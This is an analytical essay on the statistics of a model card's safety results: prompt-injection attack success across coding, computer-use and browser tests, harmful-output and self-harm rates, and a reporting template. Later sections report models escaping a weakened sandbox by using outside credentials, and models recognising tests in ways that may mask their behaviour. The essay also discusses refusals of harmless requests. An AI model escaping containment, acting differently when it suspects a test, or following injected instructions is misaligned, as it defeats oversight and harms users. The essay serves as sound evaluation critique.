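In the coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 per model. Without added safeguards, 562 attempts (7.03%) succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 45 (0.56%) against Opus 5, a reduction of 92%. But the number of scenarios with at least one success fell by only 43%, from 23 to 13.

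Both figures are correct. The attacker broke fewer scenarios, and it also succeeded much less often in the ones it did break. In the 23 scenarios where Opus 4.8 failed, 12.2% of attempts succeeded. In the 13 where Opus 5 failed, 1.73% did. Multiplying the share of scenarios broken by the success rate within them gives the attempt-level rate:

- Opus 4.8: 57.5% × 12.2% = 7.0%
- Opus 5: 32.5% × 1.73% = 0.56%

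The first factor fell by 43% and the second by 86%. The scenario count leaves out the second factor, because a scenario that breaks once in 200 attempts counts the same as one that breaks 100 times.

Which figure is better depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. The 92% applies to someone who hides one instruction in a file and hopes a coding agent will read it, because that person has roughly one attempt. The 43% applies to someone who can try 200 variations on the same task. For attackers in between, we can roughly estimate the figure if each model's broken scenarios are all equally easy to break and the attempts are independent.

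| Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, Opus 4.8 | Scenarios broken, Opus 5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 92% |
| 10 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 88% |
| 50 | 23.0 | 7.6 | 67% |
| 200 (measured) | 23 | 13 | 43% |

Real scenarios differ in difficulty, so the rows for 10 and 50 attempts are only illustrations. The reduction shrinks with more attempts because the attacker soon succeeds in every scenario it can against Opus 4.8, but continues to succeed in additional scenarios against Opus 5.

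The 43% reduction is probably statistically significant, but Anthropic doesn't give the number needed to confirm it, which is how many scenarios broke for only one model. If the two models had faced separate sets of scenarios, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from 5% to 66%. They faced the same 40, so McNemar's test, which uses the missing number, is more suitable. If all 13 of Opus 5's broken scenarios were among Opus 4.8's 23, the split is 10 to 0 and the p-value is 0.002. If none were, the split is 23 to 13 and the p-value is about 0.13. The gain is significant if Opus 5 failed in no more than five scenarios where Opus 4.8 didn't, which seems likely because related models tend to share weaknesses.

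Treating all 8,000 attempts as independent gives an interval of 89% to 94% for the attempt-level reduction, which is too narrow because the attempts are grouped into scenarios. Accounting for the grouping widens the interval to about 87% to 95% if the successes were spread evenly over the broken scenarios, and further if most of them came from a few scenarios. In either case, the reduction is very unlikely to be noise.

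The measured reduction also depends on the setting. With thinking off, successful attempts fell from 17.44% to 0.41% and broken scenarios from 38 to 8, reductions of 98% and 79%. A company seeking the most flattering figure could therefore have reported a 98% reduction, while a critic could have reported 43% from the same table.

### An attacker trained on earlier models

Anthropic optimised the coding attacker on these 40 scenarios against an unnamed "previous set of models" and then ran it on the newest ones. If the previous set included Opus 4.8, the attacker had been optimised against only one of the two models compared, and some of the 92% reduction comes from old attacks transferring poorly to a new model. Tests built from an older model's failures have the same bias.

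The results for other models fit this explanation but don't prove it. With thinking on, the attempt-level rates were 0.31% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.45% for Claude Mythos 5, both newer than Opus 4.8. All three newer models were below 0.6%, while the oldest was at 7.03%. Either better safety training or an outdated attacker would produce this pattern.

The computer-use test provides some reassurance. The reduction was again 92%, and Anthropic says only that it optimised the attacker directly against the test cases, without mentioning earlier models. The browser test, which used attacks from professional red-teamers, also found a large improvement.

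Results from people attacking Opus 5 directly would be more convincing. Earlier cards reported on a bug bounty in which participants attacked the latest model, but Anthropic was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the card.

In another respect, the test was harsher than real use. The attacker could practise on the exact scenarios and make 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker doesn't usually know the target's setup and risks detection with every try. The coding test may therefore overstate both how often attacks would succeed in practice and how much Opus 5 improved.

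### Computer use: one scenario with all the failures

In the computer-use test, successes fell from 200 out of 2,800 attempts to 15, and all 15 were in one of the 14 scenarios. In that scenario 7.5% of attempts succeeded, slightly more than Opus 4.8's average over the whole test.

Removing the vulnerable scenario would leave Opus 5 with no failures in 2,600 attempts, and the reduction would rise from 92% to 100%. If the test had included one more scenario like it, Opus 5's rate would have been 1.0% and the reduction about 86%, assuming Opus 4.8's rate stayed the same. If 14 scenarios were drawn at random from these 14, with replacement, the vulnerable one would be missing from 35% of samples and appear at least twice in 26%.

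A developer shouldn't report the rate calculated without the awkward scenario, because the choice to drop it depends on having seen the result. The calculation does show how much of the rate depends on that one scenario.

The fall from seven broken scenarios to one is also borderline significant. The p-value depends on whether the scenario that broke for Opus 5 had also broken for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic again doesn't say. If it had, six scenarios improved and none got worse, and the p-value is 0.031. If it hadn't, seven improved and one got worse, and the p-value is 0.07.

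When Anthropic added probes, which are filters that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions, one more attempt out of 2,800 succeeded. Anthropic dismissed the increase as noise, and it deserves credit for that because few developers point out how little a number in their own table means.

One result in the coding table needed the same warning. Adding probes to Mythos 5 lowered the attempt-level rate from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. With only 36 successful attempts before and 33 after, chance can easily spread them over a few more or fewer scenarios, so the probes probably didn't create three new weaknesses.

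### Browser use and a headline about zero

For browser use, Anthropic ran ten attempts in each of 129 environments, first with no safeguards and then with auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* put this result in its headline. The article itself qualifies the claim, explaining that the zero depends on auto mode and that the rate without it was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. The card supports the headline of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) much more firmly. The passage under that headline is about the separate Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark.

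The problem may not be solved. By the rule of three, no failures in 129 scenarios leaves an upper limit of about 2.3% on the failure rate, assuming the scenarios resemble a random sample of those a browser agent will meet. They don't really, because Anthropic curated them and chose environments in which the model was certain to see the attack. That choice makes the test harder than ordinary browsing, but the test may still not include the kinds of attack that someone will invent next year.

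Ten attempts are also too few to reliably find a rare weakness. If one attempt in 100 would succeed in a scenario, all ten would fail 90% of the time. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues, which often needed dozens of queries, broke several filters that had stopped every fixed attack.

The headline also attributed the result to the model, when it was mostly due to auto mode. With auto mode on, two earlier models, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, also scored zero, and one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8. Opus 5's zero is therefore not evidence that it solved a problem the earlier models hadn't. With auto mode on, the 100% relative reduction from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is a difference of one failure.

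Less resistant models are better for judging auto mode itself, since they leave it more attacks to stop. Opus 5 resisted every attempt in 118 of the 129 scenarios without auto mode, so auto mode could make a visible difference in only 11. It reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 81 to 1 for Opus 4.8 and from 71 to 0 for Mythos 5.

The figures without safeguards are the strongest evidence in the card that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Broken scenarios fell from 81 to 11, a reduction of 86% (interval 76% to 92%). The share of attempts that succeeded fell by a similar proportion, from 31.5% to 3.7%. Even if none of Opus 5's 11 broken scenarios were among Opus 4.8's 81, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked, so errors in a language model's judgement are less of a concern.

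A low attack success rate in coding didn't always mean a low rate in the browser. Mythos 5 was slightly harder to attack than Opus 5 in coding, but in the browser, without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against it succeeded.

### Single harmful requests: 1.1 points or 44% more failures

On single harmful requests without a system prompt, the harmless response rate fell from 97.46% for Opus 4.8 to 96.34% for Opus 5. Anthropic describes the new rate as "slightly below" that of recent models. The harmful-output rate rose from 2.54% to 3.66%, a relative increase of about 44%.

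The margins of error are 0.13 and 0.16 points. If they are ordinary 95% margins, the increase is between 0.9 and 1.3 points, or between 35% and 54%. The margins could be too narrow, because the prompts cover seven languages and the results combine runs with thinking on and off, so some responses may be closely related. But they would have to be several times wider for chance to be a good explanation of the increase.

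Anthropic's wording is fair in percentage points, as OpenAI's "on par" was for its jailbreak results, but it obscures a relative change of similar importance, which this time reflects badly on the developer. A reader who accepts "92% fewer successful attacks" from the card should also accept "44% more harmful responses", since both are relative changes from low baselines.

Anthropic traced the extra failures mainly to illegal substances and disordered eating, where the model sometimes gave more practical detail than a harm-reduction answer needed, such as numeric targets tailored to the user. The harmful-output rate on disordered eating rose from 2.30% to 3.11%. The extra failures might be milder than the existing ones, but a yes-or-no score doesn't measure severity.

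Opus 5 also refused fewer harmless requests (0.09% against 0.35%). Per 10,000 requests of each kind, it gave 112 more harmful responses and 26 fewer needless refusals. If a product receives more than about four sensitive but harmless requests for every harmful one, Opus 5 would avoid more needless refusals than it would add harmful responses. But most people would not weigh the two equally, so this doesn't settle which model is better.

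On the consumer site claude.ai, where the model has safety instructions in its system prompt, the harmful-output rate rose from 1.21% to 1.46%, a relative increase of 21% (interval roughly 7% to 36%). The regression was therefore smaller for users of the site than for companies that build on the bare model.

### Self-harm: a tie on single requests, and too few conversations

Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both gave harmless responses to 99.28% of single requests about suicide and self-harm, a failure rate of 0.72%. The margin of error on each rate is about 0.2 percentage points, so Opus 5's true failure rate could be a third lower than Opus 4.8's or 50% higher.

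In longer conversations with a simulated user, Opus 4.8 responded appropriately throughout in 61% of cases and Opus 5 in 69%. Both scores are well below 100%, so saturation isn't hiding a gain, but the results still don't establish one. The margins of error are 10 and 9 points, so the difference is 8 points, give or take about 13.

About 90 or 100 independent conversations per model would typically give margins that wide. Detecting a true rise from 61% to 69% with 80% power would take about 550 per model. Running more conversations of the same kind would help here, unlike running more single requests, because even a large test of single requests has few failures to compare.

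The Claude models also rank in nearly opposite orders on the two tests. Mythos 5 had the best score on single requests, 99.67%, and the worst in conversations, 54%. This reversal could be luck, because Mythos 5's conversation score has a margin of error of 14 points, and even its 15-point gap from Opus 5 falls just short of significance. The reversal therefore doesn't show that the single requests reward the wrong behaviour.

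Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and found changes that the scores don't capture. Opus 5 was less likely to promise that it would always be available, which they considered an improvement. But its answers were often too long for someone in distress and included more speculation about possible diagnoses. Anthropic describes the result as mixed, and it revised the claude.ai system prompt before release. On claude.ai the scores were 85% and 90%, again with margins of error too wide to tell the models apart.

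### How reporting changed before and after this card

The Opus 5 card improves on Anthropic's earlier practice by reporting the number of scenarios. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attackers using 200 attempts broke through in the graphical interface 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and the Opus 5 card also has 14 computer-use scenarios. If the earlier test had 14 too, the safeguards' 21-point gain came from three scenarios. Readers are likely to assume a much larger sample when they see "78.6%" than when they see "11 of 14".

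Still earlier, Anthropic reported that browser safeguards cut the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and the rate included only attacks that the model encountered. That 1.4% is not comparable with Opus 5's zero because the number of attempts, the environments and the safeguards all differed.

Headlines can hide the same differences. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on another benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, and its full headline said the model fell "alarmingly often". Opus 5's attack success rate per attempt in the unprotected browser was 3.7%, a little below 4.7%, although the tests are too different for a real comparison. The Opus 4.5 article described an alarming failure and the Opus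 5 article a possible solution, partly because the first emphasised many attempts and the second emphasised auto mode.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) repeats two claims from the release that show good and bad ways to report a low rate.

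Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those were the only two categories, about three-quarters of the earlier blocks concerned cybersecurity. But these figures don't include the original block rate, which could have been one request in 50 or one in 50,000, so a user can't work out how much difference the change will make.

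The other claim comes with much more information. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment the model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

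The fall from 21% to 3.1%, or from roughly 380 scenarios to 56, is a clear gain. The difference from Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios, and confirming it would take about 120,000 scenarios per model. The test could still measure a large improvement on Mythos 5.1, but it may have little room left to measure the next one.

Another weakness is that the models may have known they were being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a separate set of audits in which Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a choice, in 43% of transcripts. Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often this happened but gives little idea of how it changed the model's behaviour.

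That omission could matter a lot near the floor. If the same shares applied to the sandbox test, and neither model ever escaped when it recognised a test, the escape rate in the remaining scenarios would be 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 5.2% for Opus 5.5, which reverses their order. The assumption about escapes is extreme and the shares come from a different test, so this only illustrates how easily awareness could outweigh a difference of 0.2 points.

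Developers could also say in advance what result would change their decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's judgement that the model was below the company's next biological-risk threshold, but asks what higher score would have reached it. Likewise, a developer who states before the test the smallest worthwhile reduction in the harmful-output rate can't count a smaller one as a success afterwards.

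### A reporting template

The template below lists the facts a reader needs in order to check a safety gain. The last column gives them for the Opus 5 coding result with thinking on and no added safeguards.

| Item | What to report | Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, coding attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Failures and total cases for each system | 562 and 45 of 8,000 attempts (calculated from the rates); 23 and 13 of 40 scenarios |
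| Both rates | Old and new, with the unit | 7.03% to 0.56% of attempts; 57.5% to 32.5% of scenarios |
| Absolute change | Percentage points, with an interval | 6.5 points fewer attempts; 25 points fewer scenarios (4 to 46) |
| Relative change | Percentage, with an interval | 92% fewer attempts (about 87% to 95%, or wider); 43% fewer scenarios (5% to 66%) |
| Independent scenarios | Their number, and how many broke for only one system | 40, the same for both models; overlap not given |
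| Judge error | False-positive and miss rates, or how people checked the labels | Not given |
| Attempts allowed | Number per scenario, and what the attacker trained on | 200; trained on the same scenarios against earlier models |
| Refusals of harmless requests | The rate for both systems | Not given for this test; in a separate coding test, both completed 99.82% of permitted tasks |
| Headroom | Whether the old system failed often enough to show a gain | Yes, with 23 broken scenarios, though 13 remain for the next model |

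The intervals are calculated as if the two models had faced separate scenarios. Anthropic could improve them by publishing a 40-row table of the number of successes in each scenario for each model. The table would also show the overlap and whether a few scenarios accounted for most of the failures.

The line on harmless requests matters even when the coding result looks this good. In a separate test of permitted and malicious coding tasks, Sonnet 5 showed the same trade-off as on claude.ai. It refused 92.37% of the malicious tasks, more than Opus 5's 89.00%, but completed only 91.55% of the permitted ones. Anthropic had already acknowledged in Sonnet 5's card that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

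A shorter version for a summary could read, "An attacker trained on earlier models succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8, a reduction of 92%. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, it still succeeded at least once in 13 of them, compared with 23 for Opus 4.8."
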